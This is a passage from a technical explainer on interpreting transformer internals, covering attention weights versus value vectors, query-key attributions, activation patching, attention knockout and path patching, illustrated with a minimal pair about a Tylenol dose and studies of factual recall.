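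That is an improvement, but for a minimal pair it can still pick out the wrong head. Suppose two heads at the colon attend to the digit and everything else they receive is the same in both runs. Their value vectors, mapped back to full width, have two entries:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the digit, in both runs | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Value vector for "1" | (0, 3) | (−1, 0) |
| Value vector for "8" | (0.2, 3) | (2, 0) |
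| Length of the weighted vector for "8" | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| Contribution to the contrast | (0.12, 0) | (0.30, 0) |

Head 1 has six times the weight of head 2 and adds a vector nine times as long, but head 2 contributes 2.5 times as much to the contrast. Most of what head 1 adds from the digit is the same for a 1 and an 8, so it cancels in the subtraction. The two prompts have identical attention maps, so a researcher who looked only for changed weights would miss both heads.

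Values account for a substantial part of context-specific behaviour in real models too. Adler and colleagues predicted each head's output from average weights and average value vectors, then divided the error into a part from unusual weights and a part from unusual values. In prompts with five worked examples of a task, such as "hot:cold", unusual values accounted for 35% of the error in GPT-2 and 42% in Gemma-2-2B. As with the algebra for a single head, a different order of subtraction would give somewhat different shares. In Gemma, the part from unusual weights was slightly larger for random strings of tokens than for the worked examples, so unusual weights alone don't show that the model is using the context.

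### Tokens that hold information from elsewhere

A head that attends to "8" in layer 20 may be retrieving information that earlier layers moved there from "I just took". Because the prompts share a prefix, comparing the two attention maps removes some of this ambiguity, but each map is still just as ambiguous on its own.

Information about the digit may also have been copied to a later position. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of such a relay in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from the "a" in "a real laugh" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and wrote information about Zambia into the state at "a". A later head then attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to that "a". It was responding to the information about Zambia, not to the word itself.

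In controlled sentences, this head tended to attend from a country to a city outside it. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight on "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, as expected if the head responds to a mismatch. The median weight for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, higher than for Zambia but far lower than for Ivory Coast, so the mismatch is probably only part of the explanation.

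A single head can also do several unrelated things. Luger and colleagues examined one that helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. The same head also links the pieces of long words and the two parts of a year. For example, the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. If a similar head linked "000" to "1" but not to "8", the maps for the Tylenol pair would differ because of a mechanism for years, unrelated to doses.

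### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers argued over these problems before large causal models became common. In 2019, Jain and Wallace claimed that attention is not an explanation. They studied text classifiers in which a recurrent network processed the words and a single attention step then combined the results. The attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changed when they removed the word. For many texts, they also found very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. They argued that the weights therefore do not show why the model made that prediction.

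Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year that this depends on the definition of an explanation, since a prediction may have more than one valid explanation. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each text while leaving the rest of the network unchanged, so no trained model had produced those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to give similar predictions with different weights. They then tested both sets of weights in a simpler classifier that processed each word without context, and the weights from ordinary training worked better. On some datasets, equal weights did about as well as learned ones, which made those datasets unsuitable for testing attention.

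The dispute concerned classifiers with one attention step, so its figures don't apply to a model with hundreds of heads, but its main lesson does. Attention weights can suggest which heads to investigate. To show that a head matters, researchers need to intervene on it and compare the effect with that of intervening on random heads. Many later studies, including the one on negation, examine the weights first and then intervene.

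### Measuring a head's contribution to the contrast

A better measure than the weight is how far a head moves the state in the direction of interest. If u is a direction of length 1 and each value vector is mapped back to full width, the contribution of position j through one head at t is

c(t,j) = u · [α_B(t,j) v_B(j) − α_A(t,j) v_A(j)]

One choice for u is the normalized contrast, Δ(l,t)/‖Δ(l,t)‖. With this choice, the contributions of all the heads and feed-forward networks up to layer l at a suffix position add exactly to ‖Δ(l,t)‖, although some may be negative. Another choice is a direction from separate material, such as the one for "terrified", which limits the measurement to one kind of difference.

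In the two-head example, with u = (1, 0), the contributions are 0.12 and 0.30, which gives the right order.

One limitation of this measure is that it also assigns nonzero contributions to tokens whose value vectors have not changed, when attention weight shifts from them to the digit. Another is that if a feed-forward network computes the danger from facts that attention has brought together, projecting onto a danger direction attributes the result to that network and almost none of it to the heads.

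*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) gives some evidence that attention weights are a better guide to a token's influence on the output when value vectors are included. The paper compares the total attention each token received in Qwen2.5-0.5B with the sensitivity of the model's outputs to small changes in that token's embedding. Over 85 documents, the average rank correlation was 0.534 for the weights alone and 0.635 after multiplying each weight by the length of the vector the head wrote. These totals combine every head and every later position, so they are weak evidence about any one head.

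*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to features from sparse autoencoders. For a source feature at one position and a target feature at another position in the next layer, each head's "loading" is the product of its attention weight, the strengths of both features, and how strongly its value and output matrices map the source to the target. A head with a high attention weight has a loading near zero if it carries nothing from the source towards the target. The method links only features in neighbouring layers, because the number of possible paths through heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers.

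### Why a query matches a key

None of these measures explains why a head attended to the digit in the first place. Kamath and colleagues address this with query–key attributions. A head's score is a dot product of a query and a key, and each is a linear function of a hidden state once layer normalisation is approximated as linear. If the hidden states are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

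s(t,j) = Σ_i Σ_k f_i(t)ᵀ W f_k(j) + bias and error terms

Here f_i(t) is the part of the state at t that belongs to feature i, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term is the amount by which a pair of features, one at the attending position and one at the attended position, raised or lowered the score.

In one minimal pair, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Researchers expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Instead, one group of heads attended from the colour word to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they did not. "Banana" is part of the shared prefix, so its states are identical in both prompts, and the important difference is which heads attend to it.

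To test this, Kamath and colleagues replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads. The first group attended less to "banana", the second attended more, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also responded differently to "18+5=23?" and "18+6=23?", where they attended from "23" to the 5 or the 6.

For a minimal pair, the change in a score also splits exactly. Leaving out the division by √d_k,

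Δs = q_A · Δk + Δq · k_A + Δq · Δk

where Δq and Δk are the changes in the query at t and the key at d. The first term comes from the digit's changed key. The second comes from a changed query, which means that information about the digit had already reached position t. The third needs both changes. In the first layer, Δq is zero and only the first term remains.

A change in a token's attention score does not by itself determine the change in its weight, because the softmax also depends on the other scores. Suppose a head gives the digit a weight of 0.2 and "Tylenol" a weight of 0.8. If the score for "Tylenol" falls by 0.98, the digit's weight doubles to 0.4 although its own score hasn't changed. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet identify such competing effects automatically.

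They also found that when they stopped some heads from attending to a token, later heads seemed to compensate. They could get the same effect by altering fewer than half as many heads if they held the other heads' attention fixed. An attribution can therefore correctly explain why a head attends to the digit, even though the model could work without that head.

Other methods try to identify a few directions that account for a match between a query and a key. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides the space of queries and keys into small, interpretable parts and reports how much of an attention score those parts leave unexplained. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) searches for the low-dimensional features that earlier components write and that cause a head to attend to a token.

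### Layers without an attention map

Hybrid models such as Qwen3.5 have ordinary attention maps only in their softmax layers. If a linear attention layer never fades or erases any of its running summary, its output is

Σ_{j≤t} (q(t) · k(j)) v(j)

The dot product acts as a weight, but it can be negative, and the weights need not sum to one. If the layer fades or erases old content, the digit's effective weight also depends on every token between the digit and position t. The digit can also erase part of what the summary held about the prefix. If a 1 and an 8 erase different parts, later positions receive different information about "I just took", even though the states at those tokens were identical.

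In a hybrid model, a linear layer may have carried information directly from the digit, so a zero weight on the digit in every softmax layer doesn't rule out direct transfer. An alternative that requires no attention map is to measure how sensitive the output is to the digit's embedding. Maiorca and colleagues measured sensitivity to token embeddings in Mamba and RWKV-4, which have no softmax attention. The pattern across tokens agreed with transformers' attention about as well as a transformer's own sensitivity did. But this sensitivity describes the effect of a very small change in the embedding, and replacing a 1 with an 8 is a large change.

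## Replacing states and blocking attention

Activation patching can show whether later positions depend on a hidden state. For the Tylenol pair, it replaces a state in the 1000mg run with one from the 8000mg run, or the reverse, at one layer and position at a time.

### Patching every layer and position

Take two prompts of equal length, A and B, that lead to different answers. Let m be the model's preference for A's answer over B's, measured as a difference in logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. The full procedure is:

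1. Run prompt A, save every hidden state h_A(l,t) and record the preference m_A.
2. Run prompt B and record its preference m_B.
3. Choose a layer l and a position t. Run B again, but replace h_B(l,t) with h_A(l,t) and let the model compute everything that comes after it.
4. Record the new preference m(l,t) and calculate the recovery score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every layer and position.

The recovery score is

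Rec(l,t) = (m(l,t) − m_B) / (m_A − m_B)

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored A's preference. If m_A is 3, m_B is −2 and the patched run gives 1, the score is (1 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.6. Patching each layer at each token position takes 1,280 runs per pair for a 32-layer model and a 40-token prompt. Curth and colleagues limited their study to about 30 stories per setting because the method requires so many runs.

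The score is unreliable when the two prompts barely differ in their effect, because its denominator is then close to zero. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) studies how models count the letters in a word. It kept only pairs in which the preferences differed by more than 0.5 and the model preferred the right answer when given the unaltered prompt. Curth and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model's most probable answer differed between the two prompts.

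Datta and colleagues also explain that they use logits instead of probabilities because a shift in logits can look negligible on the probability scale when an answer starts out very unlikely. With two possible answers, raising the logit difference by 3, from −6 to −3, raises the probability of the first answer from 0.2% to 4.7%. The same increase from −1.5 to 1.5 raises it from 18% to 82%.

A score can also be negative, which means the patch pushed the model further from A's answer. Curth and colleagues set negative scores to zero, but Datta and colleagues kept them because they were looking for parts of the network that suppress the right answer.

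### Reading the map

The scores form a map with one cell for each layer and position, and some cells have the same value in every causal transformer. Patching the embedding at the differing token turns prompt B into prompt A, so the score at layer 0 and position d is exactly 1. The score at the last prompt token in the final layer is also 1, because the model predicts the next token from that state alone. Patching a state in the prefix or an embedding in the shared suffix has no effect, because these are identical in both prompts. In the final layer, the score is 0 at every position except the last, because no later layer reads those states.

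These values follow from the architecture, so only the cells in between provide evidence about a particular model. If the score at d stays near 1 up to layer 10 and then falls, later positions have received most of the relevant information from d by about layer 10. If the score at the last prompt token rises to 1 at layer 20, all the relevant information has reached that token by then. Between those layers, the information is at other positions, and a high score at one of them indicates that the information passes through it.

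Curth and colleagues point out that a high score at d has two possible explanations. The information may not have left d yet, or the last prompt token may receive it directly from d in a later layer.

Their own experiment used short family stories. In one, Michael's son John has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model has to complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". For the main patching tests, they wrote stories of different lengths in which the only relationships were "brother" and "sister". They then replaced one of these words with a word for a parent, uncle or aunt, which changed the right answer.

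In longer stories, information generally left the replaced word in earlier layers, especially when the word was in the middle of the story. It also began to reach the last prompt token earlier on average, though not in stories with a wider range of relations. Most models incorporated the story's final relation last.

Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 such stories. The trained models passed information about earlier relations forward to later family words, before any question about a person appeared in the text. This effect was clearest when training changed all the model's weights instead of only the attention weights.

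The trained models also gave different maps depending on the direction of the patch. Putting the state of "brother" into a story containing "uncle" had little effect, but the reverse patch worked much better. Curth and colleagues found that later positions attended more to words like "uncle", probably because a brother or sister usually leaves the final answer unchanged. By the time they replaced the state of "uncle", information about it had already spread to other positions, where the patch could not remove it. Less had spread from "brother", so little remained to counteract the new state. The asymmetry disappeared in the more varied stories, but it is still a good reason to patch every pair in both directions, because a low score in one direction may only mean that the old information had already spread.

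### Why success at the differing token proves little

Patching the differing token in an early layer will change the answer even if the model stores only the word there. At layer 0 the patch replaces the word, and in layer 5 it may still do little more than that. The model then computes the danger at later positions, using "8" instead of "1". A score of 1 at the digit shows that the answer depends on something there, but not that the model represents danger there.

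An experiment in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) illustrates the problem. Three models were given prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the right continuation is "linguist". Patching in states from a prompt about an actor changed the models' predictions when applied at the subject in early layers or at the last token in late layers. The task requires little more than copying a word from the first sentence, but researchers might take this pattern as a sign of meaning moving through the network.

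Zhang and McCoy also repeated the patching with artificial states. For each layer, they trained a simple encoder that represents a sentence as a sum of word-and-role pairs, such as "actor" with "subject". They then changed the model's states by the difference the encoder predicted for swapping the subject. The resulting scores correlated with those from ordinary patching at 0.9998 or higher in all three models. In this task, information about which word fills which role is enough to reproduce the whole map.

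### Three hypotheses

In the original Tylenol pair, the model cannot recognise an overdose at the digit. It could do so in a sentence that names the drug and the unit first:

"My Tylenol dose today, in grams, was 8, and all my pain is gone."

The other version has a 1 in place of the 8, and both end with "Assistant:". The model might warn the user about the 8 in any of these ways:

- Direct reading: the model combines the 8 with "Tylenol" and "grams" at the digit, and the colon after "Assistant" reads the danger from there.
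- Relay: the model recognises the danger at the digit, a position in between such as "gone" picks it up, and the colon reads it from that position.
- Late formation: later positions read only the number from the digit. They get the drug and the unit from elsewhere and work out the danger themselves.

All of these explanations predict that patching the digit will work in early layers. They can differ on when the patch should stop working, but this doesn't reliably distinguish them. Under direct reading, the patch should work until the colon reads the digit. Under a relay, it should stop working once "gone" has read the digit, which may be much earlier. Under late formation, it should stop working once later positions have read the number, which could be early or late.

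Patching the suffix is more informative. If the colon position gets its information directly from the digit, patching the positions between them should not change the answer. A relay predicts that patching "gone" will change the answer in a band of middle layers, but late formation predicts the same result if the model works out the danger at "gone".

Attention knockout shows which positions must attend to the digit for the model to produce the warning. Geva and colleagues implement it by setting the attention score from one position to another to minus infinity in every head of a layer, as the causal mask does for later tokens. They block several neighbouring layers at once because information could otherwise pass between the two positions in the layer just before or after. Direct reading predicts that blocking the colon's attention to the digit will remove the warning. A relay predicts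 that this block will have little effect, but that blocking the attention of "gone" to the digit will remove the warning. Late formation predicts either result, depending on where the representation of danger forms.

If the danger first appears at the digit in the output of layer r, no later position can read it from the digit before layer r + 1. Blocking attention to the digit only in layers 1 to r should therefore have little effect if the model uses direct reading or a relay. If this blocking removes the warning, later positions must have used information that was at the digit before the danger appeared there.

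The most useful test keeps the word and changes its contextual meaning. For example, the 8 in "My screen time today, in hours, was 8" is harmless, so the researcher replaces the states at the 8 in the Tylenol prompt with the states at this one. The warning should disappear if later positions get the danger from the states at the digit. If they get only the number from those states, the warning should remain, because the number is still 8 and later positions can still attend to "Tylenol" and "grams".

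The replacement has to cover the digit's state in the chosen layer and all higher ones. Otherwise the digit can attend to "Tylenol" in a higher layer and recover the information that the dose is dangerous. The test also needs a control that uses the state of a digit with the same meaning from another prompt, such as the 8 in "My paracetamol dose today, in grams, was 8". If this replacement also removes the warning, the operation itself has probably disrupted the model.

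| Intervention | Direct reading | Relay | Late formation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the digit in middle layers | Works until the colon reads it | Works until "gone" reads it | Works until later positions read the number |
| Patch "gone" in middle layers | No effect | Changes the answer | Changes the answer if danger forms there |
| Block the colon from the digit | Warning disappears | Warning remains | Warning disappears if danger forms at the colon |
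| Block "gone" from the digit | Warning remains | Warning disappears | Warning disappears if danger forms at "gone" |
| Swap in a harmless 8 | Warning disappears | Warning disappears | Warning remains |

The swap therefore tests whether the representation of danger forms at the digit, and the blocking tests show which position reads from it. A further check is to block the digit from attending to any earlier token except the first. This should remove the warning only if the digit's meaning depends on the earlier words.

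### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a 32-layer model's preference for a warning is −4 when the digit is 1 and 4 when it is 8, a difference of 8 points. All the results below are invented.

| Intervention | Layers | Warning preference afterwards | Share of the 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Starting from the prompt with 1 (−4)* | | | |
| Patch in the 8 at the digit | 6 | 3.8 | 98% restored |
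| Patch in the 8 at the digit | 16 | −3.2 | 10% restored |
| Patch "gone" | 14 | 1.6 | 70% restored |
| Patch the colon | 14 | −3.6 | 5% restored |
| Patch the colon | 26 | 3.6 | 95% restored |
| *Starting from the prompt with 8 (4)* | | | |
| Block the colon from the digit | All | 3.6 | 5% lost |
| Block "gone" from the digit | 1–12 | −2.0 | 75% lost |
| Swap in the 8 from the screen time prompt | 6 and above | 3.2 | 10% lost |
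| Swap in the 8 from the paracetamol prompt | 6 and above | 3.6 | 5% lost |

The patching results show that important information leaves the digit between layers 6 and 16, is at "gone" around layer 14, and reaches the colon by layer 26. The blocking results agree, since attention to the digit is needed at "gone" but not at the colon. Together, these results are consistent with the model recognising the danger at the digit and relaying it, but they are not enough to establish that it does.

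The swap is evidence against a relay, because a harmless 8 removes only 10% of the difference, and the control, an 8 with the right meaning, removes 5%. So "gone" seems to take little more than the number from the digit, and the danger forms at "gone" or at other positions after the digit. If the harmless 8 had removed 85% and the control still 5%, the same results in the other rows would have supported a relay.

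### Following a single connection

Path patching limits a change to one connection, whereas ordinary patching lets a changed state affect everything that comes after it. The researcher alters the output of a sender, such as one attention head, and lets the change reach only a chosen receiver, whose other inputs stay the same. The researcher then puts the altered receiver into an otherwise normal run. To test a relay, the researcher would patch the connection from the digit to "gone" and then from "gone" to the colon.

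*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) used path patching on a task in which the meaning seems to form at the differing token. One prompt contains correct sums, such as "1+1=2" and "2+2=4", and ends with "3+3=". In the other prompt, every example answer is one too high, as in "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", and the model should answer 7. The prompts differ at several tokens, each of which is wrong only because of the sum before it. For example, the 3 is one too high only because it follows "1+1=", and the causal mask allows the model to detect this at the 3 itself.

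In Gemma-2 9B, Ye and colleagues found two groups of heads that form such a route. Heads in one group attend from each example's answer to the equals sign just before it, where the model has probably already prepared the correct sum. Heads in the other group attend from the final equals sign to the example answers. Patching the most representative of these heads moved the preference 27% of the way back towards ordinary addition.

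To check the result, the researchers replaced the outputs of six heads in the second group with the same heads' outputs from the prompt with correct sums. Accuracy on the altered sums fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference.

Ye and colleagues also added the heads' outputs to an unrelated prompt, "2=2" followed by "3=". The combined output of nine heads made the model favour the next number, 4. Individual heads produced only part of this effect. For example, one promoted the next number, while another suppressed the original. The heads therefore carry something closer to "add one" than to any particular digit, which fits direct reading of a meaning formed at the example answers. One weakness is that they searched for the heads using prompts with four examples, on which the model was right only 33%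 of the time. The 86% comes from prompts with 16 examples.

### The studies of factual recall

Work on how models recall facts made both patching over a whole grid and attention knockout widely known. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a method they called causal tracing to compare three runs of GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They left the first run unchanged. In the second, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which was usually enough to make the model answer incorrectly. In the third, they added the same noise but restored one hidden state from the first run.

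Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Restoring late-layer states at the last prompt token also had a strong effect, as it must in any causal transformer.

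To test the role of the feed-forward networks further, Meng and colleagues restored a state at the subject but held the feed-forward outputs there at their values from the noisy run. Restoring states in the lowest layers then had little effect, so their effect had depended on the feed-forward networks above them. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values did not have a similar result.

Causal tracing shows where restoring a state can repair the answer. The following year, Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout to find where information has to travel. Using about 1,200 facts per model, they blocked the last prompt token from attending to the subject over nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it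 by 35–45%, with the strongest effect in earlier layers.

This pattern supports direct reading. Geva and colleagues found that the state at the last subject token gains many related words across the layers. For example, the state for "Iron Man" promoted "Marvel" and "Stark". Setting ten early feed-forward outputs at that token to zero reduced the rate of related words by about 88%, while doing the same to attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

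In a test similar to the swap in the Tylenol example, they also gave later attention layers the subject's states from an early layer, which encode the same name but contain less added information. The model then retrieved the right answer through attention up to 50% less often. Attention at the last prompt token therefore seems to use more than the name itself. This is better evidence than early patching would be that a meaning forms at the subject.

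### Do other models recall facts this way?

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that attention outputs at the last subject token had a strong effect in GPT-J's earliest layers. But holding the attention outputs at their values from the noisy run hardly changed the effect of restoring other states. The paper concludes that attention is not important to recall there, and suggests that early attention was recognising a name made of several tokens.

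Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found the same disagreement between tests in Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model, but interpreted it differently. Restoring early attention outputs had a large effect, while holding them at their noisy values had little effect. They argue that the second test had not suppressed attention enough, so they set the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero and counted how many of the model's 50 most probable words related to the subject. On this measure, early attention mattered more than the feed-forward networks in both models, but less in the GPT models.

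This shows that the balance varies between models, but it's weaker evidence that Qwen stores facts in its attention layers. Early attention also assembles names, as Busigin and Pinter found for split words, and a model can't recall facts about a name it is unable to assemble. The two exceptions are also closely related, since the DeepSeek model is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) raise a broader challenge in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 facts that the model already answered correctly. One prompt was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German".

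They first looked for the earliest layer whose states for "Angela Merkel" they could reuse in all higher layers without changing the model's answer, "German". Then they tested which layers up to that one the model needed. They kept some of these layers and fed each one the output of the previous kept layer. In the layers they skipped, they used states from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers. They searched step by step, skipping as many layers as possible each time.

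Hochman and colleagues then allowed the search to end in any layer to see whether the model could reach the same answer in another way. The table gives averages, with layers numbered from zero and the embedding counted as a step.

| | Llama, main path | Llama, alternative path | Qwen, main path | Qwen, alternative path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer on the path | 4.6 | 13.9 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| Steps on the path | 5.9 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
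| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

The search found an alternative path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. For about a third of the facts in each model, joining the start of one path to the end of the other also worked.

These results partly agree with the earlier studies. The main paths end in early to middle layers, and replacing the states above that point with those from the other person's prompt spoiled more than 94% of answers, so the entity's position is clearly important. But the finished state alone was often not enough. When later layers received it and all earlier layers had states from the other prompt, Llama answered correctly in only about 56% of cases and Qwen in about 44%. In the remaining cases, other positions must also have needed information from the entity's earlier layers. Direct reading may therefore be a series of reads over many layers.

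The evidence for redundancy is strong, but "non-contiguous" describes Qwen better than Llama, where two thirds of the main paths skipped no layers. The results also don't establish that each necessary layer stores part of the fact, because a layer might only put the state into a form that the next one can use. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge this possibility when they define the paths, but their conclusion about distributed storage goes further. They don't claim that the model normally uses the alternative paths, which may be leftovers from training.

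### Backup routes

Redundancy affects how to interpret every intervention in this section. Suppose the colon can get the information about danger from either "gone" or "pain" alone. Blocking one route changes nothing, because the other still works. Patching either position into the safe prompt produces the whole warning, so the two recovery scores add up to 2. If the colon instead needs both, blocking either route removes the warning, but patching only one position has no effect.

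The model may therefore still use a route or position even if blocking the route or patching the position has no effect. Researchers should use both methods and intervene on groups of positions. Even then, later heads may compensate for a blocked route, as Kamath and colleagues found.

Redundancy may also explain why tracing is a poor guide to where to edit a model to change a fact. Geva and colleagues cite the finding that researchers can change a fact by editing weights in layers other than those where tracing locates it. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works if it alters any necessary step on the path, whether or not the fact is stored there.

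Tracing is also less precise than a map with one row per layer suggests. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once, ten in one of its examples. A peak at layer 15 may therefore come from any of the layers around it.

### Unnatural states and misleading directions

Random noise and zeroed states, like those in the punctuation experiments, are unnatural for the network. A state from a real prompt can also be unnatural when its neighbours come from a different prompt. In the study by Hochman and colleagues, the states about Bill Gates conflicted with those about Angela Merkel. When the researchers repeated the search without the conflicting states, the alternative paths had about the same number of steps but ended later, at layer 17.7 instead of 13.9 in Llama and 20.9 instead of 18.1 in Qwen. The length of these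 paths seems to be a fairly stable property of the models, but their location depends partly on the method.

Patching only part of a state introduces a different risk. Researchers may want to change one direction, such as the one for "terrified", and leave everything else alone. For a direction v of length 1, the patched state is

h_B + [(h_A − h_B) · v] v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that this can change the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. Suppose a state has two entries. The first is 1 in prompt A and −1 in prompt B, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 in both prompts, but would change the answer if it became positive. The paper calls the first kind of direction disconnected and the second dormant.

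If we now patch along the diagonal, v = (0.71, 0.71), the result is different. The difference between the states is (2, 0), and its part along v is (1, 1), so the patched state is (0, 1). The second entry is now active and changes the answer. Neither prompt activates this entry on its own, yet it looks as if the model used the diagonal direction to distinguish them. The same can happen when a researcher patches several directions together.

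One check is to patch the whole state. In this example, that gives (1, 0) and leaves the answer unchanged, which exposes the problem. But a direction can include a component that later layers ignore without being misleading, because directions the model uses may include such components too. A patch is more worrying if it gives the remaining part a value that it never has in normal runs.

### Inputs of different lengths

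Patching requires a matching position in the other prompt. If one prompt has an extra token, copying by position number puts one word's state where another word's state belongs. The fixed points of the map also change, because replacing one embedding no longer turns prompt B into prompt A.

The simplest solution is to choose replacements with the same number of tokens. Hochman and colleagues replaced each entity with another of the same type and token length at the same positions. For the Tylenol swap, the screen time prompt would need as many tokens before the 8 as the Tylenol prompt has. When a study tests the effect of an inserted word, such as "not", researchers can align the matching words and leave out the inserted ones, as Yoon and colleagues did.

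Datta and colleagues compared words of different lengths, such as "apple" and "ada", and averaged the scores for positions before, at and after the word. Averaging makes the prompts comparable but loses detail, since a comma that relays the information is grouped with every other token after the word. They also gave larger scores more weight so that many small ones would not hide a strong effect. For scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.3 and the weighted average is 0.7. A high score for a group may therefore come from a single position, and researchers can identify that position only by going back to pairs whose tokens line up.
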